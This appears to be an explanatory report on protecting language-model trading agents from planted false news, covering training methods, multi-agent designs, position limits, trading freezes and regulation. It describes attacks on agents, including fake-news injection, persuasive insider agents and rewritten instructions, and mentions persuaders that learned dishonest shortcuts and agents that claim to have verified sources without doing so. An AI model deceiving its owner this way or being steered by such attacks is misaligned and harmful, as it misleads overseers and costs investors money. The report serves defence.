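Genuine news moves prices too, so the detector can't tell from the later price alone whether a post was manipulative and still needs labels. It also learns almost nothing from promotions that failed to move the price. The promoter in this design fills in 20 templates taken from real posts, so it may be much easier to catch than one that writes freely. Shi and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods in their simulations, but their program flags comments and doesn't trade.

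Rewarding a trading agent for its profits, instead of training it on labels, can teach it to trust false news. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, false good news left accounts richer on average, so an agent trained on those profits would have learned to believe it. The timing of the reward also matters. If an agent buys a promoted token at $1.50 and the price reaches $3 within an hour but falls to $0.90 the next day, a reward based on the price after an hour teaches the agent that the promotion was good news.

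When the trainer has created the events and knows which are true, the reward can depend on the truth instead of the market. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) rewards a model against exactly calculated probabilities. Its purpose is to imitate how people form beliefs, including biased ones, but the same approach could teach a trading agent to believe in proportion to evidence. If the correct probability is $p^*$ and the agent's estimate is $q$, the reward could be

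$$-(q - p^*)^2$$

The scoring would penalize an agent both for believing copied posts and for ignoring independent reports. If the agent sees ten copied takeover posts and says 50% when the correct probability is 2%, it would lose 0.23. With ten independent reports, the correct probability is 91%, so an agent that still says 2% would lose 0.79.

Language models can also learn to be better manipulators. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), persuaders rewarded only for results took dishonest shortcuts, and training them first on honest examples helped only for a while. The persuader in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) learned to find out what its target believed before arguing, and its skill carried over to models it had never practised on. Persuaders like these would make realistic training opponents.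 Because their skill can carry over to new models, a real attacker can prepare without access to the owner's agent, so at least one trained persuader should be kept out of training and used only in the final test.

### What a model knows when it gives in

Some models retain the relevant knowledge even while repeating a majority's wrong answer. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) asked models questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. Three scripted peers then gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. The models adopted the peers' answer between 8% and 90% of the time.

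Ni and Zou looked for the unstated step, here Spain, in the internal activity of the models that had given in. In Qwen3.5-4B, the step ranked among the top 100 candidate words 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated entity did. The difference was 22 to 24 points in Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 E4B, but only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B. When they hid the model's earlier answer, the difference was at least 25 points in all four models, so the models weren't just copying the step from that answer.

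Wang and colleagues saw something similar in written reasoning, where untrained models usually worked out the right answer before deferring to a cue. Here, training has to teach the model to use what it already knows, which should be easier than teaching it new facts. But strengthening the hidden step restored the original answer only in the two Qwen models, and a model that represents Spain internally may not believe its first answer was right. An owner can also have the agent record a decision before it sees other agents' opinions.

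Models also can't reliably identify when they should have kept an answer. Hu (2026) points out in *One Axis, No Brake* that abandoning an answer is harmful exactly when that answer was right. A filter that blocks only harmful changes would therefore have to identify which of the model's original answers were correct. The best signals of correctness in six model families scored between 0.64 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A confidence filter that caught about 95% of harmful changes also blocked most of the helpful ones. Altering the models' internal activity affected how often they gave in, but harmful and helpful changes rose and fell together.

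Hu recommends adding information before the model reconsiders, from a varied group of peers, retrieved evidence or an outside verifier. Variety helps because a unanimous wrong group led to harmful changes about 2.2 times as often as a divided one. Training an agent to rely on its own confidence can therefore help only up to a point, and less with news than with quiz questions. It can teach the agent to recognise that it has no information about an arrest, but not to know whether the arrest happened.

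### Looking for the original source

An agent could instead learn to look for the original source, such as a company's stock exchange filing, before it trades. Returning to the trade that gains 3% or loses 6%, assume that a check always reveals the truth and takes no time:

| Chance the report is true | Average result without a check | Average result with a check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
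| 20% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 67% | 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 2.55% | 2.85% | 0.3% |

Checking is most valuable at the acting threshold, where the agent is least sure what to do. Delay makes checking less valuable because the price may rise in the meantime. If a claim is 80% likely to be true, checking first still beats buying at once if at least half of the 3% gain remains afterwards. If it is 95% likely to be true, about nine tenths must remain.

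A trainer could therefore give the agent a search tool and base its reward on the final trade, minus a small penalty for each search. The agent should then learn to check only doubtful reports that could lead to a large trade. The trainer should confirm from the software's records that the agent opened the filing, since agents can learn to write "I have verified this" without doing so. Some training cases should include forged filings on lookalike websites, and others should include true reports that have no filing yet. Otherwise the agent will learn to buy whenever it finds an official-looking page and to treat any report without a filing as false. No one seems to have published results from training a trading agent to do this.

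### Training against injected instructions

AI companies already train models to resist prompt injection. In 2024, OpenAI described one approach, the instruction hierarchy, which teaches a model to continue its original task when a web page or tool result contains a conflicting command. This training gives the model no practice in judging whether a news report is true.

No published work seems to measure how much this training helps against false information. The indirect evidence is mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted both injected instructions and false claims in Microsoft's simulated market, but in Wang and Saxena's trials, unlabelled fake news often changed the decisions of the later Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two tests are too different to show whether injection training also protects against false information. Until someone tests the same model against both kinds of attack before and after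 injection training, it is safer for owners to assume that the training provides no protection against false news.

### A plan for one trading agent

No study has yet shown that any of these training methods protects a language-model agent that handles money. The results for preference training, consistency training and Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning come from quiz questions and puzzles. Spooner and Savani's market maker traded only in a simulation and did not read any text. The proposal below combines methods tested on other tasks.

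This method also requires a model the owner can retrain. Someone who connects Claude or ChatGPT to a brokerage account usually can't retrain the model, but they can write the threshold for acting into the agent's instructions and run the same tests.

The example agent buys shares in small US companies on takeover news, and each trade gains 3% or loses 6%. The trainer starts with recorded trading days from after the model's own training ended, and writes several versions of each event:

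| What the agent reads | What it can find | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| One report of a real takeover | The company's filing | Check, then buy |
| The same report with no takeover behind it | A denial, or a forged filing | Check, then don't buy |
| Ten posts that copy one unconfirmed report | No filing | Don't buy |
| Ten posts from ten independent sources | No filing yet | Buy if the chance of truth exceeds two thirds |
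| A neutral company notice | Nothing relevant | Do what it would have done without the notice |

True and false reports should have the same mix of lengths, urgent phrases, named authorities and positions in the prompt, so that the agent can't use any of these to tell which reports are false. The share of false reports should vary between simulated feeds, and software should show the agent how reliable each feed has been. Training can begin with preference pairs, then move to reinforcement learning with the rewards for trades and the small penalty for searches.

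The final test should use later dates and different companies than the training did. It should also include a manipulation technique, a prompt layout, a model that writes fakes and a persuader that has learned from its own attempts, all kept out of training. The owner then compares four agents on the same events: the original, the original with the threshold in its instructions, the trained one, and one trained on similar material without any manipulation. The last comparison matters because, in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, just training Gemma 2 2B on its own answers produced two thirds of the reduction that one form of consistency training did.

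The test needs hundreds of events. If the trained agent buys on 30% of false reports, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 30 events and 5 with 300. The owner should repeat the test after any retraining, because Gupta and colleagues found that ordinary further training made every model they tested follow wrong suggestions more often.

The owner could set the pass mark using Gupta and colleagues' rule for selectivity, under which the loss of useful influence may be at most half the reduction in harmful influence. An agent would pass, for example, if training cut how often it buys on false reports from 60% to 20% and on true reports from 90% to 75%, because the 15-point loss is less than half the 40-point reduction.

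The trained agent may still earn less than it did before training. If half of all reports are false, training improves its average result per report from −0.45% to 0.53%. If only one in ten is false, the result drops from 2.07% to 1.91%, because the good trades it now misses outnumber the bad ones it avoids. Training makes no difference to the average result when about 16% of reports are false. The owner should estimate how common false reports are on each feed before deciding where to use the trained agent, and update the estimates regularly, since manipulators may move to the feeds where agents are easiest to fool.

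## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

The trained agent in the last example would still buy in response to one in five false reports. Its owner therefore also needs protections that work even when it believes a lie. One is to divide the decision among several agents, so that deceiving one is not enough. The others are rules that ordinary software applies to each order before it reaches the market.

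### Separate analysts or a debate

Wang and Saxena compared their single GPT-4o-mini agent with three teams. In the chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, which reports to a trader. The team with separate analysts has one each for the company's fundamentals, its price indicators and the sentiment about it, and all three report to an aggregator, which briefs the trader. In the debate, three analysts write their own assessments and discuss them for two rounds before the trader reads the whole record.

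They attacked each team with one fake for each technique, on eight stocks, five times each. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack changed the action:

| Technique | Single agent | Chain | Separate analysts | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Made-up indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Fake consensus | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| Selected evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
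| Sentiment | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| Average | 75% | 28% | 9% | 74% |

To see why the debate failed, suppose a false post reports that police have arrested a chief executive. The sentiment analyst cites the arrest and recommends selling. The other two write that the trend is upward and the accounts are sound. Then they read their colleague's assessment and add the arrest to their own reasoning, and by the second round all three recommend selling. The trader sees three analysts agree, although their agreement comes from one post. If the analysts work separately, the aggregator receives one alarming assessment and two that don't support it. It writes a cautious summary, and the trader does nothing.

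The planted story appeared in an analyst's output in every run, whichever team the agents worked in. Resistant teams were protected because the trader decided not to act on it, so an owner can't tell a resistant team from a vulnerable one by searching the logs for the story.

These success rates compare each team's decision with what the single agent would have done without an attack. When Wang and Saxena compared each team's decisions with those it made without an attack, the rates were 31% for the chain, 10% for the separate analysts and 84% for the debate.

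A system this cautious may treat a true report the same way if only one analyst has seen it. The experiment included too little genuine trading to show how often that happens. Extra agents also slow decisions. TradingAgents, a popular open-source system with several teams of agents, takes more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration.

### Hostile posts in one channel

Separate analysts should help most when they read different material. Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, tested this by putting hostile posts only in the social media feed, while the news and fundamentals analysts read genuine material. The posts were always negative about Apple. Sua and colleagues varied their share of what the social media analyst read from 15% to 75%, and measured how much the attack changed the month's return, in percentage points:

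| Who weighs the evidence | 15% hostile | 45% hostile | 75% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single agent that reads everything | −5.2 | −5.7 | −5.4 |
| One coordinator above three analysts | −0.6 | −3.6 | −4.4 |
| Two coordinators that exchange views | −0.3 | −2.2 | −1.4 |
| One coordinator for good signs and one for bad | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Three coordinators that each compare two channels | +0.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 |

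The single agent lost about as much when 15% of the posts were hostile as when 75% were. A single coordinator protected the team from a few hostile posts but not from many. Posts with randomly chosen positive or negative sentiment did no harm on average. The main pattern held when Sua and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

The experiment covered only Apple stock in November 2021. In a month when Apple fell, the same posts might have saved the agent money. GPT-4o-mini had also probably seen news about November 2021 in training. The ranking of the designs is therefore more informative than the size of the losses.

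### When a vote protects and when it doesn't

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na and colleagues) avoided the training-data problem by using later data, covering five assets over 61 trading days in the first quarter of 2026. In a full trading team running on GPT-4.1, replacing 10% of the news articles with fakes turned 22% of the available decisions into sales when the attacker wanted sales, and 19% into purchases when the attacker wanted purchases. Replacing 80% raised the rate for purchases to only 31%.

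A persuasive agent inside the team did more damage. Na and colleagues made one of the two researcher agents in the team's internal debate argue for the attacker's choice, appealing to authority and the fear of missing out. This produced 42% of the available sales and 53% of the available purchases. Attackers who could rewrite an agent's instructions did the most harm when that agent had the final say, so the agent that makes the last decision should not be the only one enforcing the safety rules.

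Na and colleagues then gave the same three analysts (for prices, social media and news) four ways of reaching a decision. These are the success rates when a tenth of the news was fake:

| How the analysts decide | Attacker wants a sale | Attacker wants a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1% | 44% |
| Revise after reading each other, then combine | 2% | 14% |
| Pass the analysis along a chain | 5% | 42% |
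| Report to one decision agent | 6% | 24% |

Majority voting almost eliminated forced sales but did worst against forced purchases. On 45% of the days when the team would not otherwise have bought, at least one honest analyst was already voting to buy, so the attacker needed only one more vote. When the attacker planted fakes for two of the three analysts, the success rate for forced purchases rose to 69%. Voting therefore protects a team only against claims that all the honest analysts disagree with.

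Mutual revision was the best defence against fake news promoting a purchase when the agents used GPT-4.1, but the worst when they used Qwen3. With Qwen3, the attack succeeded 85% of the time against mutual revision and 43% against voting. These rates come from only 48 and 106 days because Qwen3 bought on most days anyway.

The number of changed decisions was again a poor guide to losses. On a $100,000 portfolio, the persuasive insider cost the owner an average of $60 per attempt, while the fake news changed a fifth of the decisions but earned the owner $4. Over the whole period, the voting team beat holding the assets by 12.3 percentage points without an attack, but by only 0.3 points with fake news that promoted purchases. The lead of the team with one decision agent fell from 5.4 points to 1.4. The voting team lost far more to the attack, but an owner who looked only at its final balance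 could miss the loss because the result was close to the market's.

All three studies found that a team can resist manipulation better than a single agent. In Na and colleagues' tests with GPT-4.1, attacks that promoted purchases succeeded 70% of the time against the single agent and 29% to 48% of the time against the teams. Results were mixed when agents discussed their views. Debate gave no protection in Wang and Saxena's study, mutual revision helped one of Na and colleagues' models and harmed the other, and opposing coordinators did well in Sua and colleagues' market. Those coordinators were told to look only for good signs or only for bad ones, which may have kept them from drifting into agreement. None of these comparisons used a model released in 2026, so an owner should repeat them on the model he plans to use, with fakes that push in both directions. Until then, the safest arrangement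 is to give the analysts different material and collect their assessments before they see each other's.

### A limit on what one report can move

The easiest rule to apply limits how much an agent can buy or sell in response to one unverified report. Suppose a false report leads an agent to buy $16,000 of a share, as repeated fake reports did in Wang and Saxena's simulation, and the share then falls 5%. The agent loses $800, but would have lost $100 if the rule had limited the purchase to $2,000.

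If the report is true and the share rises 5%, the agent earns $100 instead of $800, so the limit costs the owner $700. The limit prevents any single lie from doing great damage, but it reduces gains as well as losses, so it doesn't make an unprofitable agent profitable.

A spending limit also makes the agent less attractive to attack. In the earlier token-pool example, the attacker made $3,740 from an agent that spent $20,000. If the agent could spend only $2,000, the attacker would make about $350 before fees, while still risking $10,000 of his own.

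One way to limit an unverified item's effect on an order is to run the agent twice, with the item and without it, and cap the difference between the two orders. The cap should apply to all unverified items about the same asset combined. Otherwise an attacker can get around a $2,000 cap by posting eight stories, each of which leads to a $2,000 purchase.

The rule should cover sales too, though limiting sales can lose the owner money when bad news is true. If an agent holds $16,000 of a stock and may sell only $2,000 before the price falls 20%, it loses $2,800 on the remaining $14,000. An owner might therefore set a higher limit for sales than for purchases.

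Wang and Saxena also suggest making the limit depend on a report's trust score, so that an agent can trade less on a report with a low score. They expect position limits to be among the first defences owners adopt, but haven't measured how well the limits work.

Wang and Saxena tested a different kind of limit in the simulated market described earlier. They capped each agent's position and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3%. These limits kept 400 agents from worsening a crash that began elsewhere, but 6% of runs with a fake headline still crashed because the agents sold before any of them had lost 3%.

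When the software sold the agents' shares at a 3% loss instead of halting the agents, the share price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. The first sales pushed other agents past their loss limits, and those agents' sales pushed still more past theirs. If an agent trades the same shares as many others, its loss limit should therefore stop it from trading and leave the decision to sell to its owner.

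### A second source

An agent can also wait to act on a report until a second, independent source confirms it. In the simulation with 400 agents, a fake headline lowered the price by about 9.6%, but by only 0.1% when the agents acted only on confirmed headlines. That result follows from the set-up, because the fake headline never had a second source. A more useful test let the confirmation check fail for some agents. When it failed for half of the 400, as could happen if a second outlet copied the first, the market crashed in 88% of runs.

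Checking the source's name isn't enough. Wang and Saxena replayed four real hoaxes: the Emulex press release, the Associated Press tweet, a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon and a false 2022 tweet in the name of the drug company Eli Lilly. These hoaxes had reached the public through a press-release service, a hacked news account and fake verified accounts. A filter that accepted well-known channels would probably have let all four through.

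Some models look for confirmation without such a rule. GPT-5.6 Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about the Associated Press tweet and the Pentagon report, usually explaining that the item needed confirmation. But it sold everything every time it read the Emulex release, so an owner shouldn't rely on the model to decide when confirmation is necessary.

If the news is true, an agent that waits for a second report misses the price movement before that report arrives. Suppose genuine news raises a share by 3%, and 2 points of that come before anyone confirms it. A $16,000 purchase then earns $160 instead of $480. For a small company that only one outlet covers, confirmation may never come. The rule also does nothing about agents that react to prices, because they can sell when a price falls without reading any news.

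### Automated fact-checking

A program can look for evidence about a claim instead of waiting for another outlet to repeat it. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, wrote 60 scenarios in which a research agent finds a false or misleading document, and asked 19 models whether to include it in a summary for the user. On average they included 89% of the documents. He then added a sentence refuting the document, a critical note about its source, or both:

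| Model | No help | Refutation | Note on the source | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 15% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 43% | 12% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 45% | 25% | 7% |
| Command R+ | 98% | 77% | 38% | 32% |

The note on the source helped every model more than the refutation did. Notes are also easier for an owner to prepare, because those on regular sources can be written in advance, while a refutation needs new research for every claim. But a note won't help if someone has hijacked a good source's account.

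Schlichtkrull supplied ready-made refutations and notes, all of them correct. He says real fact-checking systems judge only 60% to 65% of claims correctly. Suppose a system is right 62% of the time about true and false claims alike, and a report is as likely to be true as false. A report that the system approves then has a 62% chance of being true, which is still below the two thirds an agent needs to break even on the earlier trade that gains 3% or loses 6%. The system would also reject 38 of every 100 true reports. Schlichtkrull tested no genuine documents, so his experiment doesn't measure how often true reports would be rejected.

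Misleading claims often recur, so Schlichtkrull suggests that agents consult databases of earlier fact-checks, but these won't contain a new hoax. When Wang and Saxena replayed the 2013 tweet with President Obama's name in it, Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the item a hoax. When they changed the name to "the President", the model sold in 96%.

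Each check also adds delay and expense, so Schlichtkrull proposes that agents first decide which claims are worth checking. A trading agent could run the full check only on reports that would lead it to move more than $2,000.

### Signed announcements

A stricter rule allows the agent to act only on announcements the issuer has signed, or on filings its software fetches directly from the regulator. This rule would have kept an agent from acting on the false Emulex release, if the company had kept its signing key safe. It wouldn't protect the agent from a false statement signed by the company itself, because a signature proves only who made the statement.

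Requiring signed news would seriously limit an agent that trades on breaking news. A company is unlikely to sign the first report that police have arrested its chief executive, and a newspaper may reveal a takeover days before either company files anything. The rule suits an agent that trades slowly on earnings and completed deals. Wang and Saxena point out that the infrastructure for signed news doesn't exist yet, and nobody has measured how the rule would affect an agent's results.

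### Waiting

After the false 2013 tweet, the market recovered within minutes, so an agent that waited ten minutes before selling would have avoided the loss. But when news is true, most of the price movement may happen within those ten minutes. None of these studies tested a fixed delay on each report.

Wang and Saxena tested a delay that begins only after a sharp fall. If the price drops within a minute by more than three times its normal variation (its standard deviation in calm trading), software freezes new orders for ten minutes without input from the model. With 400 agents and a fake headline, the freeze reduced the average fall from about 9.6% to 1.1%. It also caused false alarms. In an hour with no shock, the software froze orders an average of 0.6 times when the 400 agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash and 2.4 times when they ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Raising the threshold to five standard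 deviations cut these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

The freeze cost investors nothing on average when the bad news was true. In simulations where the share lost 8% of its value, agents without these controls pushed the price 10% or 11% below its new value, and their investors ended 4 to 6 percentage points behind people who held their shares. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. This benefit depends on hundreds of agents selling at once. If only one agent had the news, its owner would usually do better by selling before the price fell.

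Brokers could also stagger when their customers' agents make decisions. In simulations where all agents had a four-minute decision cycle, 400 agents crashed the market in every run. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed it in 13% of runs, but 600 agents still crashed it in 97%.

### Asking a person

Human approval is the slowest check, so it makes sense only for large orders. If true news arrives while the owner is asleep, the agent may miss the whole price movement. None of these studies measured how often owners reject orders based on false news.

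Owners would probably miss many of the bad orders. If one order in 200 results from a fake, the owner reviews about 199 good orders for each bad one and may stop reading them. A higher approval threshold means fewer requests and more time for each. The threshold should apply to the day's total for each asset, because an agent could otherwise spend nearly $14,000 without approval in seven orders of $1,990.

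The request should contain the original text of the report, the number of independent sources behind it, and the order the agent would have placed without it. Software, not the agent, should supply these details.

An owner can apply different checks to different amounts. For example, the agent might act alone up to $2,000, need a second source up to $8,000, and need its owner's approval above that. A single false post could then lead the agent to trade at most $2,000, and small trades on true news would go through without delay.

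### What published trading systems include

Few published designs contain such rules. Wang and Saxena's review of academic trading systems, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, started with 127 papers from 2023 to 2026 and kept 15 that describe a complete trading system. None of the 15 describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, and none both records where its news came from and requires a second source.

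Wang and Saxena also examined the code of the seven systems whose code was public, because a paper may leave out a safeguard that the program contains. None of the seven enforces a loss limit or a position limit outside the model. QuantAgent's code lacks both the risk agent and the automatic loss limit that its paper describes. Two systems run model-written code on the owner's computer without isolating it, so a planted headline could do far more harm than causing a bad trade.

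All seven are research prototypes with no code for sending orders to a broker. The missing limits become dangerous when someone adds that code. This is plausible for TradingAgents, which more than 100,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub have bookmarked. The review's detailed ratings are less certain than the absence of these limits. When Wang and Saxena had a language model rate the same papers, it disagreed with them on 53% of judgments.

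### What regulators expect

Regulators already require some of these controls for firms that use conventional trading programs. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and EU rules require firms to check orders before sending them and to be able to cancel all unfilled orders at once. UK rules require a similar kill switch and tests under extreme market conditions, according to Charles Russell Speechlys, a law firm. These controls guard against orders that are too large or sent by mistake, but they would normally allow a $16,000 purchase based on false news if the account had $20,000 to spend.

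The US brokerage regulator FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in an annual report in December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The consultancy iason notes that the report advises firms to consider restricting what agents can access, tracking their actions and setting guardrails. Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, later said that firms are exploring agents that execute trades, among other types. His post *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists risks such as acting without approval and exceeding the user's authority, but not false information planted by outsiders. The post creates no new requirements.

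In February, the EU markets regulator ESMA (2026) published a briefing on algorithmic trading that covers order checks, testing and outsourcing, and touches on AI. The briefing is not binding (CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*). It treats trading as algorithmic if a program sets any detail of the order, even when a person intervenes (JD Supra, *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*). A firm therefore can't avoid the rules by having an employee approve each trade.

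Firms should also be able to explain how AI affects their programs' decisions, according to Linklaters. FMSB (2026), an industry standards body, expects such explanations to reach practical limits as models become more complex, and would put more effort into independent controls and monitoring what models do. These measures look more useful against manipulation, because a deceived agent can clearly explain that it sold because it read that police had arrested the chief executive, without knowing that the report was false.

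The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has warned that multi-agent systems might carry out spoofing or pump-and-dump schemes without human involvement, according to Mondaq. After a review of AI in retail finance, the regulator promised examples of good and poor practice later in 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change in retail financial* (2026).

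In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee wrote to the SEC's chairman about agents at retail brokers. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* says they raised investor protection, brokers' responsibilities and AI developers' accountability. Their 13 questions also covered herding and correlated trading decisions, which a limit on one customer's account can reduce but not prevent.
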